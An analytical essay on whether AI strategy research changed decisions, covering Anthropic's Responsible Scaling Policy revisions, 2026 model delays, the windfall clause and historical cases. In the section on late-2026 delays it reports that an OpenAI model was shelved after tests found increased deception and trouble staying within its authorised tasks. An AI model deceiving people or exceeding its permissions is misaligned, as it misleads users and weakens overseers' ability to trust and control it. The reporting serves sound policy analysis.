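Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. The policy moved most of the demanding requirements into the second group.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that current safeguards can't contain | Do not train or deploy the model | No general promise to stop |
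| Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A commitment for later models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a case that the company has mitigated the risks of misalignment | One threshold, at which AI could compress two years of progress into one |
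| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Overall level of risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic says it changed the policy because three problems together had made the old one unworkable. It couldn't tell for certain when a model had crossed a threshold, so it couldn't make a strong case to others that the danger had arrived. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the later requirements, such as stopping the best-resourced state hackers, were more than any one company could meet alone.

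The new policy adds the argument that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This could be right, but it depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from rivals, which Anthropic does not estimate. Suppose Anthropic's models add a 2% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' models add 5%, for a total of about 7%. A pause would remove Anthropic's 2%, so it would make the world safer if the rivals' share rose to 6%, but more dangerous if it rose to 8%.

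Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained, in which case it promises to match them. Karnofsky admits a company can rarely know this much about its rivals, and he thinks these promises do only a little good.

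GovAI's Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that the old policy began with strict safeguards that Anthropic could loosen if competitors didn't match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will tighten if competitors do better or if it has a clear lead. They see three options for the promise to pause: keep it and follow through, keep it but use an exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because a real pause would mean falling behind other developers, and relying on the exception would encourage the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They leave out a less demanding option, a promise to delay for a fixed period that the company could tolerate. Losing the promise worried them less than it might have, partly because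 they already thought a real pause was unlikely.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any reports. They also argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. And they object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals, which suggests the Roadmap has had some effect. By early April the company had launched several ambitious security research projects. Another goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. This is only modest evidence that a goal can drive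 work without the threat of a pause, because Anthropic chose a target it expected to reach and judged the result itself.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April, version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic lists version 3.4, effective from 8 July, as current.

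### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls itself "a public commitment" and says that the company will not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Habryka had been asking them about an earlier alleged promise not to push forward the state of the art in AI, and he says they presented the policy as the firm commitment he should hold the company to.

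Karnofsky concedes that people easily got this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He argues that the company could always revise the policy, and that METR's 2023 proposal had an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were racing ahead. He never wanted a careful company to slow down alone. If he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version.

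The escape clause is a better defence of the later versions of Anthropic's policy than of the original. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also allowed this if any competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

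Anthropic also didn't use the clause, and instead changed the policy before it needed to. Karnofsky thinks that invoking the clause would have taught other companies that they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, without alarming anyone. Running two incompatible safety plans at once would also have confused staff. These are reasonable arguments for an early revision, but they don't answer Habryka's objection that if the promise had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so in the policy.

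*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* distinguishes whether Anthropic broke promises from whether it benefited from people's reactions to them. One critic of the change wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. Habryka recalled a dozen conversations in fairly specific terms, though he did not name the employees.

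Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. Doubts about the policies were public by 2023. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant complained of a gap between the only actual policy, Anthropic's, and the ideal one that ARC Evals staff seemed to have in mind.

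The complaint is largely justified. The law and the policy's own text allowed Anthropic to change the policy, and it did so after about a year of argument. But the company gained credit for a stronger promise than it was prepared to keep, and it did not correct people who praised it for that stronger promise. The promise never stopped a training run. Its known effects came from staff who worked to avoid triggering it, sometimes by improving safeguards and sometimes, if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, by leaning towards favourable assessments.

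### What else the field could have done

Habryka argues more broadly that RSPs did harm by using up effort. Around 2023, he says, people worried about AI had to choose what to tell governments. One group, including him, wanted to say that progress was already too fast and that the state should limit it directly, above all by restricting how much compute a company could use for training. The other group thought it was too early for this and preferred to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and get companies and governments to commit in advance to what they would do if a model failed one. When asked, Habryka roughly estimated that 60% of the field's talent and funding went to the second plan.

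If this is right, the value of the jailbreak defences is the difference between what they achieved and what the same people would have achieved with another plan.

Another participant thought he had exaggerated, because many researchers were working on ways to detect or reduce misalignment, and because METR and Apollo Research, the two best-known evaluation groups, had moved away from this strategy at least a year earlier. A METR employee involved in hiring estimated that only two or three current staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. A critic named 14 people at METR who had been around the AI safety community for years. The employee objected that many of them had been doing policy, grantmaking or part-time work, or had come straight from university. They could both be right, since the employee was counting researchers who had left technical jobs, while the critic was counting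 people who would probably have done something else for AI safety.

The same METR employee said the organisation's purpose is to find out how dangerous AI systems are and to stay independent enough for people to trust the answer. That work is useful under either plan, because a government that wants to limit AI directly also needs to know which systems are dangerous.

Karnofsky accepted that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable, because there was much less political will to slow AI than he had expected. But he thought this was an even stronger argument against an immediate pause. He had seen laws that use compute thresholds to trigger reporting, but almost no support for laws that limit the size of training runs. Habryka replied that political support was close to what he had expected in 2023, perhaps a little better, and that he had wanted an early pause mainly because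 it would have made later ones easier. Someone who had disagreed with Habryka at the time conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine".

The 60% figure is a personal impression, but the argument would hold even if the figure were much lower. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption about what people would otherwise have done. If only one in ten of those who worked on evaluations and commitments would instead have campaigned for direct limits, the campaign lost about 6% of the field's resources. Many of them were engineers who test models, and few had lobbying experience. But some were prominent enough to influence what politicians thought was reasonable, and even a few of them could have helped such a small campaign.

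Direct limits have become easier to propose since then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving AI. The law would also put evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, which relies on the kind of expertise METR spent those years building. This gives some support to both sides. An earlier campaign might have led to such proposals sooner, but Amodei attributes his change of mind to recent advances in AI capabilities.

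### Delays and withheld releases in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

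OpenAI evidently had a standard and applied it, but the written policy may not have been decisive. Customers don't want a model that lies about its work or exceeds its permissions, so the company had a commercial reason to hold such a model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes slower releases to stricter requirements, which suggests that recent management decisions mattered more than a commitment made years before. Outside pressure may also have contributed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, came a day after the report. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

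Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold is easier to connect with a written policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner notes that this is compatible with the documentation for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, where the company had said a day earlier, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

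Without the RSP, Anthropic would have had no such threshold to announce. But under version 3.0, crossing it gives the company research goals and requires an outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report. Under the old policy, the same level of acceleration would have called for security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky believed Anthropic could not provide without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic dropped that provision less than nine months before it declared the threshold met.

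The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candour doesn't force it to stop, but there are at least two other explanations. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and companies can face legal action for misleading investors about an important risk. METR, an outside evaluator, had also just questioned Anthropic's previous assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The review was independent and METR had extensive access to private data, but Anthropic had the right to redact the findings. The review also shows that Anthropic's judgements were still disputed after the threat of a pause was removed.

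The clearest change in behaviour was a training delay at Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

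The written policy almost certainly did not require this. A lead of a few months is hardly clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and nobody has shown that all of Anthropic's competitors have contained the risk. Amodei also says the company had "recently decided" on a higher standard, which describes a new judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that the previous few months had convinced him of the need to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

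The RSP may still have shaped how Amodei thought about the delay. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to exactly this, refusing to train a model until safeguards reach a set standard. But Amodei wrote several drafts of that policy, so he may have held the view anyway. There is perhaps a three in four chance that Anthropic would have delayed training in a similar way in 2026 if no company had ever adopted an RSP. Political motives probably mattered more than the policy, since Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wants Congress to put into law.

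In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe a responsible scaling policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic's six-week slowdown was voluntary and may have been significant, but the policy does not seem to have been the reason for it, so his prediction still holds.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. The pause is closer to something the policy still demands. Version 3.0 commits the company to protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its existing ones, whatever its competitors do. If a stronger model is better at getting around the classifiers, or more dangerous when someone gets around them, holding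 it back is one way to keep that commitment. Anthropic could also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment and liability of a serious attack.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes these delays as a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that although the training delay holds up one model for six weeks, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

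Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The 60-day wait Amodei proposes for the industry would add only about four months, well short of the extra year or two he hopes pacing could provide.

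## Failed, harmful and uncounted cases

Defenders of AI strategy research cite the biological anchors forecast, the chip controls and the responsible scaling policies because these seemed to have some effect. They have no reason to list projects that had none, and some reason to leave out any that did harm. Even if the claims about all three cases were correct, the cases would be weak evidence of what an average project achieves.

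Suppose a list contains five successes, each worth £5 million to the world, and every project costs £200,000. The list looks the same whether researchers tried 20 projects, spending £4 million to produce £25 million of value, or tried 500, spending £100 million to produce the same value.

| | 20 projects | 500 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 25% | 1% |
| Total cost | £4 million | £100 million |
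| Value of the five successes | £25 million | £25 million |
| Value for each £1 spent | £6.25 | £0.25 |

With 20 projects, the successes are worth £21 million more than the total cost, so a single project that did £21 million of damage would cancel the gain. Some of the supposed successes might have done such damage, if the chip controls strengthened China's chip industry or if RSPs drew people away from a better plan.

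A small random sample would distinguish the two fields well. If someone picked ten projects at random and traced what became of each, the chance of finding no successes would be less than 2% in the first field and about 90% in the second. For American cities, DellaVigna and colleagues started with all 73 trials rather than a sample, then checked which ones the cities had adopted. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI strategy research.

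Deciding what to count is difficult. According to Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) alone produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Most papers are not written to change a decision, so a success rate per paper would be unfairly low. A rate per institute would be too generous, because almost any institute can name one success in 20 years.

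Without a sample, the best available check is to look at well-known work that the usual lists leave out or describe generously.

### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, is about how AI much more intelligent than people might escape human control. Seventeen months later, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several AI researchers announced OpenAI, now a leading developer of the technology that worried Bostrom.

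In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman called the book "the best thing I've seen on this topic" on his blog. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, says that Musk and Altman each met Bostrom at least once that year.

The clearest statement of why they started a laboratory is an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of non-profit.

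The first half of this reasoning could have come from Bostrom. Somebody who has just read that the first superintelligence may determine humanity's future has a strong reason to care who builds it. But the email does not mention the book, and the reason it gives for acting is Google, which had bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014. Musk had invested in DeepMind and told an interviewer in June 2014, before the book came out, that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because it might be dangerous. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that one aim of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.)

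In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. The remark was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about AGI, but it is still a founder's own account of the decision. Yudkowsky's writing had also influenced Bostrom, so most of the ideas in *Superintelligence* would have been in circulation without the book. Had the book not been written, there is perhaps a 15% chance that Musk and Altman would not have started a comparable laboratory by the end of 2016. Without any of the writing on AI risk, that chance might be about 50%.

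It is also unclear how far OpenAI went against Bostrom's wishes. He had written with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman about races between AI projects. Their model, in Sandberg's summary, is that a winner-takes-all contest can push developers to favour haste over caution. Creating a new competitor for Google fits poorly with that warning. But *Superintelligence* also says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and OpenAI adopted nearly the same words as its mission. Musk was less attached to the non-profit form, and wrote in a November 2015 email, since published by OpenAI, that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

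The book's effect on research funding is easier to establish. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, in January 2015, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. So the book helped fund safety research, but it may also have helped create a company that made the research more urgent. A record that counts the funding as a success should also include the book's possible role in creating the company.

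### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month as AI agents take over its research and greatly speed it up. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which the company slows down and keeps control.

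*AI 2027* has reached more people than most works of AI strategy, including some in power. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government might ever call for a pause, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

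This establishes that an important person read *AI 2027*, which is one of the five outcomes that the word "influence" can cover. The scenario may also have changed what he believed, since he took the danger seriously enough to discuss it. No government or company appears to have named the scenario as a reason for a decision. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, but by then the summer's progress was enough to alarm people who had never read it.

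The scenario's subject makes its influence harder to detect. If AI companies start to automate their research and then become worried about it, they will behave somewhat like the characters whether or not anyone has read the story. Better evidence of influence would be a decision that follows a detail of the scenario before events make that decision obvious, such as a company tightening security because of the fictional theft of model weights by China. There is perhaps a 10% chance that, without the scenario, at least one important decision by a government or AI company would have been clearly different by December 2026.

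Its effect on other researchers is easier to see. 80,000 Hours recommends it as an example of recent macrostrategy, but does not list it among its cases of influence. Analysts used the group's later model to estimate how little Anthropic's delays would slow dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had already announced the delays, so the model helped people judge the decision after it was made. Twenty months is a short time for a change in beliefs to turn into policy. For now, it is fair to record *AI 2027* as a project with great reach that is not known to have changed a decision, and to check again in a few years.

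### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is unusual in AI strategy because researchers worked it out in enough detail for a company to sign. Bostrom had suggested the idea in *Superintelligence*, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from FHI's governance centre, developed it into a proposal. An AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. A 2019 conference paper of the same name defines these as profits a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people harmed by the technology that produced the profits.

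According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, such profits would be on the order of 1% of the world's annual output. That is now about $1.2 trillion a year, not far below Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November 2026. No AI company earns close to that much, so a company that signed in 2020 would have paid nothing so far and could have had six years of good publicity.

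Even so, no company appears to have signed. One critic, writing in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, knew of none that had adopted the clause or anything similar. The critic mainly worried that a chief executive who expects to direct the donations has more to gain from winning the race than one who would have to hand the profits to shareholders. A commenter replied that the original report had proposed paying the money into a trust outside the developer's control, which would remove most of that incentive. The critic answered that practical attempts to implement the clause looked different.

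Sandberg nevertheless calls the clause an "influential" proposal in FHI's retrospective. The word is defensible if it means that other researchers took up the idea, but a reader who saw it in a list of achievements would probably assume that somebody had adopted the clause. A non-profit, the Windfall Trust, took its name from the clause and now works on a wider problem. Its Windfall Policy Atlas collects proposals for governments facing economic disruption from AI, including job losses (*Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*).

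Two companies have made arrangements that resemble it.

| | Windfall clause | OpenAI's profit cap | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Proposed 2019–20 | Adopted March 2019, dropped in 2025 | Announced October 2026 |
| What the company gives up | Part of any extreme profits | Profits above a limit on investors' returns | 5% of its shares, possibly more as its value grows |
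| Who receives it | A trust the company does not control | The non-profit that controls OpenAI | A subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns |

OpenAI capped its investors' profits before the 2019 paper appeared, so the paper cannot have caused the cap, although *Superintelligence* could have. The cap was the closest thing to a windfall clause in force at a major AI company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit. OpenAI later planned to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years, but dropped it altogether once a windfall began to look possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the non-profit ended up with 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, when it had previously held most of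 the rights to future profits.

Anthropic's fund is more recent and harder to assess. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The terms are ambiguous about how to measure each rise. A tenfold increase in value would bring the stake to 15% if each step is a 50% rise on the previous one (five steps), or to 41% if each step is half of the original baseline (18 steps). In either case, the board can decline to add anything.

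The central feature of the windfall clause is a stake that grows with success, and Anthropic's founders probably knew of the proposal. Amodei and Jack Clark had helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop. But there are simpler explanations for the fund. Anthropic was a month away from selling shares to the public, and voters were worried about AI taking their jobs. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. OpenAI had proposed a national fund with a stake in AI-driven growth that April. There is probably no more than a 10% chance that Anthropic's fund would not exist, or would be clearly smaller, without the research on windfall clauses.

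The fund is also weaker than the clause in an important way, because Anthropic had announced no timetable for distributing the money, held in shares worth about $74 billion on 23 November (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, thinks the fund shows an intention to act in the future more than an act now (quoted in Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). US charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their endowments each year, but this rule does not apply to Anthropic's subsidiary. The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares, but Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator describes those pledges as revocable.

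Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote the clause, also wrote CSET's February 2020 brief on chip export controls. Within about two and a half years, the American government had imposed sweeping chip controls, while the clause still had no signatories. Officials already had a licensing system and a reason to use it against China, but nobody with power over an AI company had a comparable reason to ask for the clause. One researcher's proposals can therefore be listed as successes or forgotten, depending on whether an institution wants them.

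### *The Population Bomb*

The standard example of harmful research predates AI strategy. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. 80,000 Hours writes that several governments acted after the book: President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of getting water, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls these measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

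The order of events makes Ehrlich's book an unlikely cause of the Indian policy. India started a national family planning programme in 1952, and in the mid-1960s President Johnson tied American food aid partly to India's efforts to lower its birth rate. India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three or more children in 1967, a year before Ehrlich supported the idea in his book. The worst coercion came after June 1975, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and her son Sanjay took up sterilisation as a personal campaign. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in a year. This happened because officials had targets to meet and courts could not stop them, and neither condition depended on the book.

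China's policy has an even weaker connection with Ehrlich. The government had been pressing couples to marry later and have fewer children since the early 1970s, and the average number of births per woman had fallen from nearly six to below three before the one-child policy began in 1979–80. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who studied the decision, says Song Jian, a missile scientist, played an important part in it. In 1978 Song met European researchers working on population models inspired by the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). He used similar mathematics to argue for one child per couple. Other scholars think China's leaders had largely made up their minds already. If Greenhalgh is right, alarming research by people other than Ehrlich did contribute to one of the century's most coercive policies.

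The American commission is the most likely of the three to have been influenced by the book, because Nixon asked Congress for it in July 1969. But its chairman, John D. Rockefeller III, had been campaigning on population since the early 1950s, and Ehrlich became a national celebrity only in 1970. The commission was also the least harmful of the three, because it could only make recommendations and could not restrict family size. In 1972 Nixon rejected its advice on abortion and on contraception for minors.

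80,000 Hours' warning still applies to the wider movement. Demographers, foundations and aid agencies spent two decades persuading governments that population growth was an emergency, and without that work the sterilisation campaign would probably have been smaller. Ehrlich's book was the movement's most famous product and gets most of the blame, much as a famous paper on AI may get credit for what dozens of people did.

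In the same note, 80,000 Hours discusses Ehrlich as a discouraging example of policymakers acting on speculative ideas and Toby Ord as an encouraging one. Both cases need the same standard of proof. If timing and rival causes clear Ehrlich of responsibility for India's policy, we should also ask whether the UN would have called for AI regulation without *The Precipice*.

### What the research cost

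No one appears to have totaled spending on AI strategy research. Many people in the field also do technical research, advocacy or teaching, and funders classify grants differently. The largest known grant is the $55 million from Open Philanthropy that established CSET.

FHI's accounts are clearer because Sandberg lists its main sources of income. Between 2005 and 2016 it received a little over £4 million from an Oxford school for interdisciplinary research, the insurer Amlin and private donors. It also won a grant from the Future of Life Institute and one worth €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI also used this money to study pandemics, human enhancement and the ethics of digital minds, so only part of the total paid for AI strategy.

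These sums are small compared with what was at stake in the decisions. If FHI's work had a 1% chance of preventing £10 billion of damage, its expected value would be £100 million, several times everything FHI received. This is why funders are willing to pay for research that usually fails. But the 1% is an assumption. If the chance was 0.01%, the expected value would be £1 million and the money would have been badly spent.

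Sandberg's retrospective is candid, but mostly about management. Its section on FHI's failures covers poor relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, messages that other parts of the university misunderstood, and an informal structure that did not suit a larger organisation. It does not list failed research projects. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that the closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

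Other parts of the history do mention dead ends. FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, produced many widely cited papers, but the institute later wound the work down because the field's likely impact looked minor compared with AI and global catastrophes. In the early years researchers also wrote papers on less relevant subjects to satisfy academic funders. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs may be at risk from automation came from a related Oxford programme, and Sandberg calls it "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Judged by citations, it would be one of the group's greatest successes, even though many who cited it got it wrong.

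### Average and marginal returns

A funder who knew all the costs and benefits could calculate the average return on past research, but would still need the marginal return, which is what the next grant would achieve. The two can be very different. Suppose a funder has paid for ten projects at £1 million each. In the order the funder chose them, they produced benefits worth £40 million, £20 million, £12 million, £8 million, £6 million, £5 million, £4 million, £3 million, £1 million and £1 million. The average return is £10 for each £1, because the benefits total £100 million. But the last two projects only broke even, and if the pattern continues, the eleventh will lose money.

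FHI's largest grant had a low marginal return because much of it went unspent. The faculty could not process enough appointments, and then it stopped hiring. The £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy was about three times what the institute had received from its main backers between 2005 and 2016, a period that includes all of Bostrom's work on *Superintelligence*. Unspent money isn't necessarily wasted, but the grant did not lead to anything close to three times as many important books.

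The example of ten projects depends on funders recognising the best ideas and funding them first, which is doubtful in AI strategy. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk and outgrew that plan after 2009. FHI gave researchers short contracts because it could not tell in advance who would do well, and it renewed only about 30% of the contracts. If funders choose almost blindly, the next project is as likely to be the £40 million one as the first was, and its expected return equals the average. Most such projects would still disappoint, because a few very large successes produce most of the value.

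A stronger argument for continued high returns is that faster AI progress keeps creating strategic questions that nobody could usefully have answered before. GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and expects demand for its work to keep growing. It now also studies what happens when an AI agent breaks the law on a user's instructions, and how the people dealing with the agent can find out who is responsible. This was a remote problem when GovAI began ten years ago and the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. In the example above, if progress creates a new question worth £15 million, the eleventh project is a good investment even though the old list has run out.

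Progress in AI can also make old answers obsolete. GovAI's researchers asked biologists and forecasters how growing AI abilities would affect the risk of an epidemic, and found that language models had already passed levels the experts had not expected until after 2030. Any safety plan that relied on those expectations needed revising. Critics of the early RSPs had asked for estimates of how test results translate into danger, and another GovAI study produced one. It estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The study's reviewers reached similar central estimates but were very uncertain.

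GovAI has an obvious interest in finding that the world needs more research like its own, and requests for advice don't show that anyone follows it. New questions also attract new people, and AI companies and governments now employ staff to work on many of these questions, so an outside group may answer one that an insider would have answered a month later. 80,000 Hours argues that extra effort could achieve a lot because probably only dozens of people do macrostrategy focused on AI, but it also says that jobs are few and employers are very selective. If good researchers are scarce, more money will mainly raise their pay or, as at Oxford, go unspent.

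Funders could measure the marginal return on their grants more directly than by studying famous successes. Every funder has a record of the applications it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. Tracing twenty of each for five years would show what the narrowly accepted projects achieved and whether the rejected ones went ahead with other funding.

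## Whether broad or narrow research produced the successes

A funder who decides to pay for more AI strategy research still has to choose between broad and narrow work. The record helps less than it should, because advocates of each claim the same successes. The chip controls look like a success for applied analysis if you read CSET's papers, but they also look like a late product of macrostrategy, because a funder worried about humanity's long-term future paid for those papers.

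### Width, user and distance

"Broad" and "narrow" run together three properties of a piece of research:

- Width is how much the question covers. "When will transformative AI arrive?" is narrower than "What would a good future look like?"
- The user is a decision-maker whom the research addresses, or who asked for it. Some research has none.
- Distance is the number of further pieces of work, such as a plan or a draft rule, that somebody has to produce before anyone can decide.

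The table applies these to the main cases and to two new ones. The first is Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's work on the moral status of digital minds. The second is a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, on how to protect model weights from theft.

| Work | Width | User | Distance | Where the classification is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Wide | None | Several steps | OpenAI's founders may have acted on it directly |
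| Shulman and Bostrom on digital minds | Wide | Mostly none | Several steps | A later paper makes requests of AI companies |
| *AI 2027* | Wide | None | Several steps | It covers one company over a few years |
| Biological anchors | Narrow | Open Philanthropy | One step | The date matters to nearly every other question |
| CSET's chip papers | Narrow | US government | One step | Mapping a whole industry is fairly wide |
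| Papers on compute thresholds | Narrow | Legislators | One step | Some discuss regulation in general |
| Proposal for RSPs | Narrow | AI companies | One step | It covers every catastrophic risk |
| RAND on model weights | Narrow | Company security teams | One step | Its top levels assume very dangerous AI |
| Windfall clause | Narrow | AI companies | None | It concerns a remote possibility |

Most of the works with a traceable effect on a decision were narrow, had a user, and needed only one more step to reach a decision. The windfall clause was even closer to a decision, but no company signed it, so these properties are not enough to ensure that research has an effect.

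Which kind of research gets credit also depends partly on how the labels are defined. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* counts both biological anchors and CSET's map of the chip supply chain as strategy research, although it puts most of CSET's work nearer the applied end. Both cases can be counted as broad if all strategy research is called "broad", or as narrow if the label depends on the scope of the question studied.

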